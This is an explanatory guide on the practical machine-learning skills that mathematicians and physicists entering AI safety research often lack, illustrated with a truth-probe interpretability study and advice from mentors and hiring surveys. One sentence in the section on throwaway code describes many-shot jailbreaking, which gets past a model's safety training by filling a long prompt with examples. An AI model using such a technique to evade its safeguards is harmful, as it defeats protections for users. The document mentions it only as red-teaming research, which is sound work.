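# Empirical machine-learning skills that theoretically trained researchers often lack

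## Theoretical training and empirical machine-learning work

AI safety researchers try to find out whether AI systems will do what people intend, and to make that more likely. Much of this work consists of experiments on existing systems. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour, often by studying its internal numbers. Evaluation researchers build tests, called evaluations or evals, that measure what a model can do or tends to do. Both fields attract theoretically trained researchers, meaning people whose main training is in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and who have little experience of running machine-learning experiments. They rarely lack mathematics, and the gaps mentors notice are mostly in practical skills. The easiest way to see what those skills involve is to follow one small project from start to finish.

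### One project, from question to result

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described such models as lists of billions of numbers that turn a prompt into an answer by very simple arithmetic. Developers set these numbers, called parameters, by training the model. They run it on an example, compute the loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction was), adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

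A trained model also produces intermediate numbers, called activations, while it processes a text. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of several dozen layers, it then computes activations for every token, which form that token's internal state. This state can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

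Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) asked in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* whether an LLM's activations contain a general signal for the truth of a sentence. They needed a model whose activations they could record, so for their main results they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters Meta publishes. The model has 32 layers and represents each token at each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers.

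They took 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). They used 1,116 for fitting and 478 for testing. A mathematician will see that a linear rule in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of 1,116 points, so success on the fitting sentences alone would mean very little.

The code runs each sentence through the model and saves the activations at the final full stop, the one position that can draw on the whole sentence. It then fits a probe at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations, and this one is ordinary logistic regression:

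*p*(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *μ* is its average over the training sentences, and *w* is the list of 4,096 weights that the probe learns in 1,000 small steps. Researchers call *w* a truth direction. Several parts of a run can be random, such as the split of the data or the starting values of *w*. A random seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and changing it shows how much a result depends on them. For this reason, Bao, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) averaged their truth-probe results over three trials in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*.

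Poulis and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on the held-out sentences. A hurried researcher could have concluded from this that the model represents truth from layer 4.

They tried the same probes on sentences with the word "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the score fell to about 0. This is much stranger than 0.5, the score expected from guessing, because it means the probes separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly but labeled them the wrong way round. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested a possible explanation for such reversals: a direction may track close association, such as that between Beijing and China, instead of truth. The two coincide in plain sentences, but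 adding "not" reverses a sentence's truth without changing the association, so "Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris and Australia are not closely associated.

That surprise led Poulis and colleagues to compare, layer by layer, a direction that flips when a sentence contains "not" with one that does not flip. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the other for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the non-flipping direction dominated. An earlier, well-known analysis had examined only layer 12, so what it described as a property of truth directions looks more like a stage in the model's processing. The team then tested harder sentences. A probe fitted to statements about how many of two cities lie in a country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities,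 although a probe fitted directly to the longer lists reached 0.82.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. One way to test use is to add a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark built one by subtracting the average activations of false statements about cities from those of true ones. They added it while LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the vector scored 0.77. A direction from logistic regression scored only 0.13, although it classified statements about as accurately. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, the two scores were nearly the same (0.58 and 0.55). The smaller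 model's results are also harder to interpret because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text containing no facts scored 0.70. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted these numbers without running the experiment.

Another skill is choosing what to compare a score with. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) places each probe score between a floor (what simple features of the input already predict) and a ceiling (the most that the full input could predict). In one test, Garg changed the data, and a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still recovered about the same share of the available range (78% before the change and 82% after), so the lower score didn't show that the model had got worse at representing the quantity. Garg also revisited four influential probing studies with a floor computed from the text alone. Some of their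 claims held, and the wording of the text largely explained others.

An evaluation of the same model would measure its answers instead of its activations. Anthropic (2026) defines an evaluation suite as a collection of tasks designed to measure specific capabilities or behaviours. Its example is a customer-support suite that covers refunds, cancellations and escalations. The two kinds of measurement can disagree. Laubrock tested true and false statements with and without "not" and found that probes recovered the statements' truth at or near the maximum in every model, but the answers of several base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) did not reflect it. An evaluation alone would have suggested that those models could not tell true from false.

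### The working day

Practitioners call this work empirical because they mostly cannot derive what they want to know from the equations, even though they have all of them. They can read every parameter and activation, but nobody knows in advance what the numbers mean. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda compares interpretability to biology because training, like evolution, produces complicated structure with no incentive to make it comprehensible. He once took apart a small model trained on modular addition and found that it used Fourier transforms, which he had not anticipated.

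Experiments on models are easy to control because a researcher can rerun a model with only one part changed, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. For example, to find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, a researcher can run it on a question about Babe Ruth, replace one chunk of its activations with those from a question about Jordan, and see whether the answer changes.

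Evaluation researchers often study long records of a model's actions. In 2025 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published work on analysing these transcripts, on protocols for elicitation experiments (which try to draw out a model's best performance), on the reliability of models that grade other models' answers, and on statistical methods for the scores. Evaluating commercial products seems to involve similar work. According to *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (2026), most of that job is setting up experiments, debugging systems that behave partly at random, and designing good metrics.

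*What is it like doing AI safety work* (2023) describes how ten AI safety researchers at various organisations spend their working hours, based on interviews by the organisation Nonlinear. Alex Turner, who had moved from theory to experiments, described both kinds of day. On theory days he divided his time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking. On empirical days he spent about six hours coding, one reading, and one or two in conversation. Ethan Perez liked being able to write something during the day, run it overnight and change it the next morning. Getting a project to work took him between one and six months. John Wentworth spent his theory days at a whiteboard, explaining the mathematics to a colleague who kept asking for examples.

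The interviewers admit that their ten interviewees are not a random sample. The interviews also date from about 2022, before coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and edit code with little supervision. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge help from one such agent, Claude Code, in developing their experiments. A researcher who codes for six hours may now spend less of that time typing and more of it checking the agent's work.

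### Mathematicians and several kinds of physicist

A pure mathematician has finished when other mathematicians accept the proof. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, argue that proof plays the role in mathematics that experiment plays in the natural sciences, making claims reliable and revealing new facts in the process. Thurston (1994) replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, disagreeing with them about a good deal, including how mathematicians check proofs. He argues that people are not very good at verifying a proof's formal correctness but are quite good at sensing where it is weak, and that reliability comes from this critical attention.

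*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes minor and major mistakes in the mathematical literature as common. Authors formally correct some of them, and specialists pass on knowledge of others by word of mouth. *Proof in the time of machines* (2023) names Voevodsky and, to a lesser extent, Wiles among the eminent mathematicians whose mistakes the community accepted for a while. Most errors can be fixed, because a proof with a sound strategy usually survives a local repair. Errors in an experiment are less likely to be fixable. If the code pairs sentences with the wrong labels, for example, the experiment may have no usable results.

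A mathematician can refute an idea with a counterexample in a minute at the whiteboard, but finding out whether the main claim is true can take years. Thurston needed two or three years to get from his geometrization conjecture to a proof of one large case. Jaffe and Quinn recall Dehn's lemma, a result about three-dimensional spaces that appeared in 1910 with a faulty proof and was not proved correctly until 1957.

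Theoretical physicists are used to looser arguments. Jaffe and Quinn write that theoretical work in physics need not contain its own verification, since experiments can check it against reality, and that Richard Feynman was content to test a mathematical statement on a few well-chosen cases. That habit works well in machine learning, but the division of labour behind it works less well. Physicists in Europe had split into theorists and experimentalists by about 1900, so a theorist can publish a calculation and leave the test to somebody else, who may take years. In some areas, such as string theory, no experiment has been available at all. In the truth-probe project, by contrast, the same three people had the idea and ran the test.

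Experimental physicists start much closer to empirical machine-learning work. They are used to calibration, control measurements and error bars, and they consider a result finished when it has survived every check they can think of and has a stated uncertainty. Computational physicists work on simulations, and find mistakes by running cases with known answers or by checking whether the result changes with the step size. Feedback may take minutes for a simulation and years for a new instrument. Physicists also differ widely in how much code they have written. Someone who analysed detector data for a doctorate may have maintained a large shared codebase, while someone who worked on quantum gravity may have written a few short scripts. Advice for physicists is therefore of little use unless it specifies which kind of physicist it is for.

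Mathematics has become somewhat more like an experimental science. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* describes how, after the computer-assisted proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, mathematicians came to expect code that others can rerun and independent checks on the computed numbers. A mathematician from an area that uses such proofs will find parts of empirical machine-learning work familiar.

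Thurston, who had programmed a fair amount, wrote that the standard of correctness needed to get a program to work at all is a couple of orders of magnitude higher than the one mathematicians require of a valid proof. He added that large programs always seem to have bugs, even when people write and test them carefully.

### How much mathematics the work needs

Empirical machine-learning work requires less mathematics than most theoretically trained researchers have. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith ask mainly for linear algebra: bases and changes of basis, matrices as linear maps, and, as a bonus, eigenvectors and the singular value decomposition. From probability they want expected values, normal distributions, log likelihood and the central limit theorem. From calculus they want gradients and the chain rule, which are all that backpropagation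 (the method for computing how each parameter affects the loss) uses. Training also involves optimisation, in the form of repeated small steps down a gradient. A mathematics or physics graduate will have met nearly all of this.

The truth-probe project used about that much. Its central formula is a dot product inside a logistic function, and its main findings come from comparing averages and directions. Some work does use more advanced mathematics. Garg proves results about when the gap between floor and ceiling disappears, and Nanda could recognise the Fourier transforms in his small model because he knew what they look like. A theoretical background helps directly in such cases, but a newcomer can begin without the advanced mathematics.

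The unfamiliar items on Nanda and Smith's list are practical. Nanda and Smith emphasise knowing the transformer, the architecture of current language models, in detail, and suggest writing a working copy of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. They also warn that the main pitfall in PyTorch, the standard programming library, is manipulating and multiplying arrays of numbers. For this they recommend the function einsum, which is based on the Einstein summation convention that physicists already know.

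Thinking to test the probe on sentences with "not" takes skills that linear algebra doesn't teach. This reference covers five of them: writing experiment code, debugging it, designing experiments, iterating quickly, and judging results that nobody can prove.

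## Weaknesses that mentors and hiring managers report

Mentors and hiring managers have written a good deal about what newcomers to AI safety research do badly, but very little of it singles out mathematicians or physicists. They repeatedly complain that newcomers wait too long before running an experiment and that their coding isn't fast or solid enough for the job.

### Reading and planning instead of testing

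Nanda had mentored about 50 people by the time of his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. In September 2025, he advised newcomers against a mistake he considers common among "academic types": spending months reading as many papers as they can find before writing any code. He recommends combining reading and coding from the start, because running experiments gives readers the context to see what matters in a paper. "Academic types" presumably covers anyone who likes to master a subject before contributing to it, which would include many theorists but also many biologists and economists.

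Lawrence Chan described a similar fault at the end of 2022 in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*. In his account, a new researcher reads a few papers that friends are excited about, forms an ambitious hypothesis, and spends months drafting a detailed plan. Those months are wasted when the plan's components turn out to work much less well than the papers suggested.

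Chan uses "touching reality" to mean getting concrete feedback on an idea, usually from an experiment. Making the idea precise enough to prove new, non-trivial theorems about it also counts, though this is less common. Inventing a formalism or writing code isn't enough by itself. A mathematician who spends six weeks refining definitions without proving a theorem is making the same mistake as a programmer who spends six weeks tidying a training script without running it.

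Chan had made the mistake several times himself. In late 2016 and early 2017 he worked for a month on tree-structured recurrent networks, an older type of language model, because it seemed clear to him that language is tree-shaped. He spent most of that time on implementation details in an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library. He thinks he would have discovered much sooner that the idea was wrong if he had trained small models on toy tasks where a tree structure should help. He had trusted an elegant argument about the structure of the problem, and theorists are good at producing such arguments.

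Another of Chan's projects, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, relied on Bayesian neural networks, which give each parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value. Prominent professors had published impressive results with them, so he trusted the method, but several months of work came to nothing. A few months later, a research engineer at the centre found that many Bayesian neural network algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed to approximate toy distributions in just four dimensions. Chan believes that trying toy problems first would have saved him a lot of effort.

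He suggests that people put off such tests because they think good ideas are scarcer than they are, so they cling to the first one, and because they trust published papers too much. He thinks the biggest reason is that experiments involve a lot of tedious work, such as cleaning data, while discussing ideas is fun. He once postponed a project's experiments for a month and a half because he dreaded the fiddly parts.

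*From Physics to AI Safety*, a first-person account by a physicist, shows how reasonable the delay can feel from the inside. The physicist, who had already built a recommendation system and a forecasting model in industry, set aside two weeks to find out whether interpretability was the right career. The physicist began with the reading list in an Anthropic job advertisement and soon felt overwhelmed. The early plan was to analyse a model with existing methods, but the physicist decided to learn the transformer from scratch first and put off existing interpretability research. The physicist justified this by comparison with physics, where students spend a long time on harmonic oscillators and hydrogen atoms before they move on. By the end, the physicist had written a clear explanation of GPT-2's architecture and a list of research questions, such as whether group theory could classify the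 circuits in a neural network as it once helped to organise the known particles.

Nanda would probably approve of much of this. He tells newcomers to code a transformer themselves, and the physicist did test ideas in code along the way. This approach becomes the mistake he describes only if the physicist keeps extending the foundational work and postponing the first experiment on a trained model. The physicist was aware of this risk, and mentioned perfectionism and a habit of spending days on initial plans.

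### The opposite fault

Chan's post also describes a second mistake, giving up on asking why anything happens. Researchers who make it believe experimental results that make no sense on reflection. They end up trying variations more or less blindly, making small improvements and following whatever is popular. They lack a gears-level model, a detailed account of how the parts of a system produce its behaviour. In the truth-probe project, for example, the score near 0 made sense only once someone had an idea of what the probe might be tracking.

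Chan describes a stereotype that people from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two online forums where AI safety researchers discuss their ideas, test too little, while academic and industry researchers explain too little. Theoretically trained researchers seem more likely to test too little, since they were trained to explain things. A theorist who follows the usual advice to test more could still overcorrect and explain too little. Chan says he has made both mistakes.

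In December 2024 Chan reviewed his own post. He still agreed with its core idea and said he would add that small concrete results keep most researchers motivated, but he no longer actively recommended the post. He had written it after talking to newcomers in 2022, some of them from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers for some months. The typical newcomer had read a few machine-learning papers and more forum posts, and was trying to combine several recent ideas into one ambitious project, sometimes one that a mentor had assigned.

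Chan thought the field had become much more empirical by the end of 2024. Evaluations had become a major area of work, people knew that Anthropic wanted junior researchers who could produce results quickly, and several others had published the same advice. His description may therefore fit the newcomers of 2022 better than those of today. But the problem can't have disappeared, because Nanda was still warning people about it in September 2025.

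### Writing code quickly enough

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, has put numbers on what he looks for. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* he lists what his strong collaborators tend to do well and gives each item a rough weight:

| What strong collaborators do well | Weight |
|---|---|
| Implement ideas quickly | 45% |
| Get things to work | 25% |
| Make good day-to-day decisions about direction | 10% |
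| Choose important research directions | 10% |
| Communicate clearly | 5% |
| Other things, such as helping teammates | 5% |

Perez groups the first two items, which make up 70% of the total, under getting ideas to work quickly. His list does not include mathematics. Someone who excels at speed can discuss an idea with him one day and tell him the next whether it worked, and has so many results that a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes feels too short. Speed includes designing the smallest experiment that tests an idea, noticing when progress has slowed, asking for help without embarrassment, and, to a small degree, typing fast. Getting things to work includes diagnosing failures and choosing good next steps between meetings.

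These are one supervisor's rough weights for highly experimental work on language models, and he explicitly excludes interpretability. He adjusts them to the person's role, putting more weight on execution for junior collaborators because he often sets the direction himself. The weights also measure what he values rather than what newcomers lack, so speed might still deserve 45% even if every applicant could code quickly. Perez's one piece of evidence about what newcomers lack is his own case. He says he was actively bad at some of these things, including implementation speed, even after about six months of research. He credits practice for his improvement and doubts that talent is the main obstacle for most people.

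In interpretability, Nanda writes that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise look promising. He distinguishes two levels of skill. The basic level is writing experiments quickly and well in a Python notebook (a document that mixes code with its output) and knowing the standard pitfalls. The deeper level is navigating a large codebase, writing code that other people can maintain, and designing complex software.

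Deeper programming skills matter much more in a big company than in a university or in independent work, because hundreds of researchers may share the same code. A mathematician could therefore publish good interpretability papers working alone and still fall short at Google DeepMind. Nanda gives no figures and doesn't say what the rejected candidates had studied. He admits that he has no great advice on acquiring these skills, except to work in larger codebases and program alongside more experienced people.

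MATS looks at coding even earlier, when it selects participants. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that some mentors use standard coding tests. Nanda sets his applicants a research task of about ten hours, which Kidd considers extremely good at identifying very strong people. Kidd also thinks technical skills are harder to learn on the job than operational ones, such as running a programme.

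### What organisations told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed people across the field about whom they want to hire. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) is based on 31 interviews of between 30 minutes and two hours, held in the winter and spring of 2024. The interviewees were senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. All were anonymous, and the published summary doesn't include how many of them held each view.

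The summary sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run many experiments, learn from each and quickly choose the next. Connectors develop original ideas that link theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough of the technical side to be useful researchers, but are best at managing people and projects. Both safety teams at the largest AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators most. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first and Iterators second. In a later comment, yams recalled many interviewees saying, roughly, that they wanted 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

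The largest companies required very strong software skills in virtually every role. Many professional developers would risk being overwhelmed by these companies' large codebases, according to yams and colleagues. Weakness in this area is therefore hardly specific to mathematicians.

Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, but few organisations wanted inexperienced ones. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" person would be useful, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people didn't have very good ones. Inexperienced Connectors are not necessarily typical of theoretically trained newcomers. The study gives no breakdown by degree, and it describes most Connectors as able to design and run experiments. A pure mathematician who loves running quick tests, for example, would count as an Iterator.

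Two readers raised good objections to the study. One, who knew about hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that the team's most important vacancy at the time was in management, and that the study undervalued research engineers, who had solved the hard problems behind one of the team's best-known papers. The other thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organisations already have a founder with a vision, so their hiring plans reflect the job market fairly well but don't reliably show which ideas the field is missing.

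In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman did 23 more interviews for MATS, this time with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Most interviews concerned technical work, and some concerned governance. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, although most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over more of the execution.

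Interviewees named several skills that technical candidates were missing:

- deeper technical training, of the kind that a machine-learning bootcamp offers
- writing code that suits its time horizon
- navigating large production codebases and quickly understanding existing infrastructure
- coordinating and communicating across teams
- research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the time

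The second item probably refers to telling apart a script that will run once and code that colleagues will build on for a year. Nanda and Perez both mention this skill. Nanda wants researchers to know when a rough version will do and when careful code will save debugging later. Perez wants a strong bias towards speed until poor code visibly slows the project down. The skill requires judging what the code is for, so even a competent programmer can get it wrong.

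MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. A theoretically trained researcher's taste in theorems, even if excellent, may not carry over to empirical work. Nanda tells researchers from other fields to expect to relearn at least some of their instincts, though he hopes they can do so faster than complete beginners.

Senior researchers can supervise only so many people, so organisations look for candidates who need little supervision. They give most weight to having worked with the candidate or to a reference from a colleague they trust, so an academic reference from a mathematician unknown in AI safety is unlikely to help much. Some interviewees thought that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

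MATS ran both studies, chose the interviewees based on its own view of the field, and has not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. It also selects the people it trains, and yams and colleagues say that selecting applicants who are 90 percent ready is more reliable than training someone from scratch. Mentors who meet newcomers mainly through such programmes see the strongest applicants, so their complaints may understate the gaps in other newcomers' skills.

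It is harder to say what evaluation teams find missing, because Nanda hires for interpretability and the MATS interviewees are anonymous, which makes it impossible to tell which remarks came from evaluation leads. MATS does say that expertise in evaluating language models can help an outside candidate get considered for safety research at a leading AI company. In his 2024 review, Chan observed that a first empirical check in evaluations can be as simple as pasting in a prompt. That makes it easy to start, but doing so teaches a newcomer little about producing a score that other people can trust.

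### Doubting one's own results

Nanda lists scepticism, above all about one's own work, among the things hiring managers look for. He tells newcomers to assume that a result is false until they have tried hard to refute it, and that more exciting results are more likely to be false. He also warns that feeling completely convinced of a hypothesis does not make it true. Novices often become strongly convinced of a research direction well before they learn to recognise a bad one.

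These accounts describe novices in general. They could apply to theorists in a particular way, because theorists are used to treating a convincing argument as conclusive. But mathematicians are also good at sensing where an argument is weak, as Thurston observed. Nobody in these accounts has tested which habit has more influence when a mathematician looks at a plot.

Nanda also notices that people new to interpretability feel they should always have a plan. In his experience, researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what the plan should be. He says another common error is straining to find a positive result in the belief that nothing else is worth sharing. He thinks better of someone who publishes a careful negative result than of someone who oversells a weak positive one.

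### What is specific to mathematicians and physicists

The closest thing to a list of mathematicians' weaknesses comes from outside AI safety. Skycak's *Failure Modes in People Who Develop Math Skills* describes people he knows who were skilled in mathematics but typically not very skilled at coding. Some struggled once a problem became too complex to fit in their heads, which would be a serious handicap in a large codebase. Others wouldn't accept practical constraints, got distracted by details of little value, or refused to do tedious work. The refusal to do tedious work matches Chan's main explanation for why people avoid experiments. But Skycak's account is one blogger's impression of his acquaintances, and Chan was writing about new machine-learning researchers of every background.

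Career advice may be one reason there is so little evidence about mathematicians. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* suggests that strong software engineers could apply for empirical roles straight away, and that people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably suit theoretical alignment research. This is a sensible first guess, but it also means that some mathematicians who would have struggled with experiments never try them, and so never write about the experience.

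Physicists have written more, though much of it is about what they can offer. *Is AI Physical?* describes physics as having tight feedback loops between theory and experiment, and AI research as in an empirical phase. The first description fits physics as a whole better than it fits an individual theorist, because the field is split between theorists and experimentalists. *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, written by the organisers of a hackathon for physicists, argues that AI safety, and interpretability especially, needs strong theory to support its many experiments, and that physics is the best hope of supplying it. The organisers were recruiting physicists, so their optimism is unsurprising. They could be right about what the field needs, but a physicist with a useful theory will still need code to test it.

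Engineers report some of the same problems as theorists, including reading for too long and sticking with a bad project. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a software developer recalls spending too much time reading an AI safety curriculum and taking notes, despite being clearly better suited to engineering. The developer then put 453 hours into a risky project over 10 to 12 months, and now thinks the team should have stopped when the research camp that launched it ended. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, an engineer who took part in an early round of MATS regrets working on a weakness in mathematics instead of building on a strength in engineering. Mathematics may also have been the wrong weakness to work on, since the research needs so little of it.

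A theoretical education doesn't prevent anyone from succeeding, either. Nanda studied mathematics as an undergraduate at Cambridge and, according to 80,000 Hours, was choosing between quantitative finance and a master's when he began thinking seriously about AI safety. Kidd has a doctorate in physics. Both are imperfect examples, because Nanda left mathematics after his first degree, before spending years on research in it, and Kidd became known for running a programme, not for his experiments. We also can't tell from two successes how many others tried and gave up.

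The evidence about particular disciplines consists of a few personal accounts, one blogger's observations and some career advice. None of these people compared mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists on the same tasks. The claim that theoretically trained researchers lack coding experience is safe only because that lack is part of how the group is defined. They plausibly also read for too long and trust elegant arguments too much, as the remarks about academic types suggest, but whether they do so more than other newcomers is unknown.

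### Signs that a skill is missing

A person's last few weeks of work are a better guide to their practical skills than their degree is. The signs below adapt remarks by Nanda, Chan, Perez and the MATS interviewees to the five practical skills. They are rules of thumb that nobody has validated as a test.

| Skill | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | You can describe a small experiment exactly, but a day or two later you still have no working version, and the obstacle is the code. |
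| Debugging | When a run gives a disappointing number, you can't say how you would find out whether the idea or the code is at fault. |
| Designing experiments | You can't name a result that would make you drop your hypothesis, or a simple standard method that yours has to beat. |
| Iterating quickly | You arrive at weekly meetings with a longer reading list or a better plan, but no new result. |
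| Judging results that nobody can prove | You believe a finding because the argument for it is elegant or its authors are famous, and you haven't listed other ways to explain it. |

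## Writing experiment code, by hand and with AI agents

A theoretically trained researcher who can describe an experiment exactly may still need days to get it running. This is usually because they lack several small skills and need all of them at once. None of these skills is hard by the standards of a mathematics degree, and colleagues who have them stopped noticing them years ago.

### What fluent researchers can do

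Most experiment code moves arrays of numbers around, so it helps to know the shape of every array, meaning its size along each dimension. In the truth-probe project, the activations from all 32 layers at the full stop of each of 1,594 sentences form an array of shape [1594, 32, 4096]. At two bytes per number, the array takes up about 420 megabytes. Saving ten tokens per sentence instead of one would take up ten times as much.

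To train the probe at one layer, the researcher takes a slice of shape [1116, 4096] and averages over the first dimension to get *μ*, a list of 4,096 numbers. Averaging over the wrong dimension gives 1,116 meaningless numbers. This mistake at least causes an error at the next step, because Python can't subtract 1,116 numbers from lists of 4,096.

Other mistakes cause no error because PyTorch stretches arrays to fit each other, which is called broadcasting. Suppose the probe's predictions for the 478 test sentences have shape [478, 1] and the labels have shape [478]. PyTorch then compares every prediction with every label, producing a 478 × 478 table. If half the labels are true, a perfect probe matches the labels in exactly half of the table, so its measured accuracy is 50%. Mathematicians already check that the domain of one map matches the codomain of another. Programmers can do the same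 with arrays by writing down the expected shape at each step and making the program stop if the actual shape differs.

Notebooks keep these arrays in memory between steps, so a researcher can load a model once and then try many small things on it. Nanda recommends making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are short enough. But running cells out of order can leave a variable holding a value from deleted code. Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, call notebooks notorious for such bugs. It is worth restarting the notebook and running it from top to bottom before believing a number.

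Small models run on a laptop, but larger ones need a GPU, a chip that does many multiplications at once. Each parameter usually takes two bytes, so the parameters alone take about 16 gigabytes of memory for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 140 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Nanda suggests starting with Google Colab, an online notebook service, and then learning to rent a machine. Hughes and Perez edit code directly on the rented machine because sending every small fix through a website wastes time. They also use tmux, a program that keeps a script running after the laptop disconnects.

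Evaluation researchers often study models they can't download, so they send prompts to the developer's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. If each reply takes five seconds, 1,000 prompts take 83 minutes when sent one after another, but less than two minutes when sent 50 at a time. Hughes and Perez therefore consider it very important to learn asyncio, a Python library for running many calls at once. Inspect, a free evaluation framework from the AI Security Institute, handles much of this automatically.

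Model replies cost money and scripts crash, so researchers cache outputs by saving each reply to disk and checking there before querying the model again. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's post does this in a few lines of code, with one file per reply, and can then stop and restart a script without losing anything. The program usually finds the right file by its hash, a short identifier computed from the prompt and settings. The commenter warns against Python's built-in hash function, which can give the same prompt a different hash in each run, so the program can't find the files it saved earlier. If an experiment needs ten separate replies to the same prompt, the hash must also include a sample number, or the program will return the first reply ten times.

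Researchers will need to trace a reported number back to the run that produced it, often weeks later. Hughes and Perez recommend saving each run's inputs, outputs and settings in one file, along with the identifier that Git, the standard version-control program, assigns to the exact version of the code. They put each experiment's scripts in a dated folder, numbered in the order they ran, and don't mind copying code from one folder to the next.

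### Throwaway code and shared code

All this copying would be a mistake in product code, and many professional programmers would object to it in research code too. Hughes and Perez distinguish two ways of working. In de-risk mode, a researcher wants to find out with as little effort as possible whether an idea is promising, and a messy notebook is the right tool. In extended project mode, the code has to last, so the team moves it into proper scripts, writes tests, and reviews each other's changes.

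Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. He first tried many-shot jailbreaking in a notebook of about 50 lines. This technique gets past a model's safety training by filling a very long prompt with examples. Nanda commented under the post that interpretability projects often stay in de-risk mode almost the whole time, because an experiment may take only minutes or even seconds.

Hughes and Perez switch modes when an idea has survived its first tests and the next stage needs a lot of computing or several people. A bug at that stage can mean rerunning days or weeks of results, and they say that code review has caught many bugs in their own projects. Some more mundane signs that throwaway code needs cleaning up are:

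- You fix a bug in one notebook and then remember two others that contain a copy of the same function.
- A colleague can't run the experiment unless you sit next to them.
- A crash near the end of a run would cost a night's work or a few hundred dollars.
- Two runs that should agree don't, and you can't tell which version of the code produced which.

Besides writing tidy code, a newcomer to a large shared codebase has to find the function that loads the data among thousands of others, work out what else will break if it changes, divide the change into pieces small enough for a colleague to review, and get it accepted before the surrounding code changes. Researchers learn very little of this from years of working in notebooks. Outsiders can probably get the closest experience by contributing to an open-source tool. Hughes and Perez published a shared set of research tools partly to give newcomers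 practice in reviews, testing and modular design.

### A first exercise with a steering vector

Nanda's guide for newcomers includes an exercise that uses most of these skills. The goal is to make GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 768 activations per token, write more cheerfully. It goes roughly as follows, with some details filled in:

1. **Get the prompts.** Ask a stronger model, through its API, for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. Save them and read all 64. If every happy prompt is about a wedding, the result will be partly about weddings.
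2. **Record the activations.** Run each prompt through GPT-2 and save the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, at the middle layer. A prompt of 12 tokens gives an array of shape [12, 768].
3. **Average and subtract.** Leave out each prompt's first token, average over the remaining tokens, and then average over the 32 prompts of each kind. The steering vector is *v* = (happy average) − (sad average), a list of 768 numbers.
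4. **Add the vector while the model writes.** Give GPT-2 some neutral openings, such as "This morning I went to", and replace each token's activations *h* at the same layer with *h* + *αv*. The coefficient *α* sets the strength.
5. **Vary the strength.** Try *α* = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With 20 openings, this produces 120 texts.
6. **Score the texts.** Ask the stronger model to rate the happiness of each text from 1 to 10 without telling it *α*, and plot the average score against *α*.

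The mathematics takes one line, but the details can easily take an afternoon. Nanda says to leave out the first token because its activations are often unusually large. Suppose they are about the same in every prompt and 30 times as long as ordinary activations. If the happy prompts have 12 tokens and the sad ones 9, the first token contributes 1/12 of its activation to the happy average and 1/9 to the sad one. Subtracting the averages leaves 1/36 of that activation, which is 0.83 times the length of an ordinary one. This could easily be larger than the difference due to happiness, in which case the vector would mostly encode prompt length.

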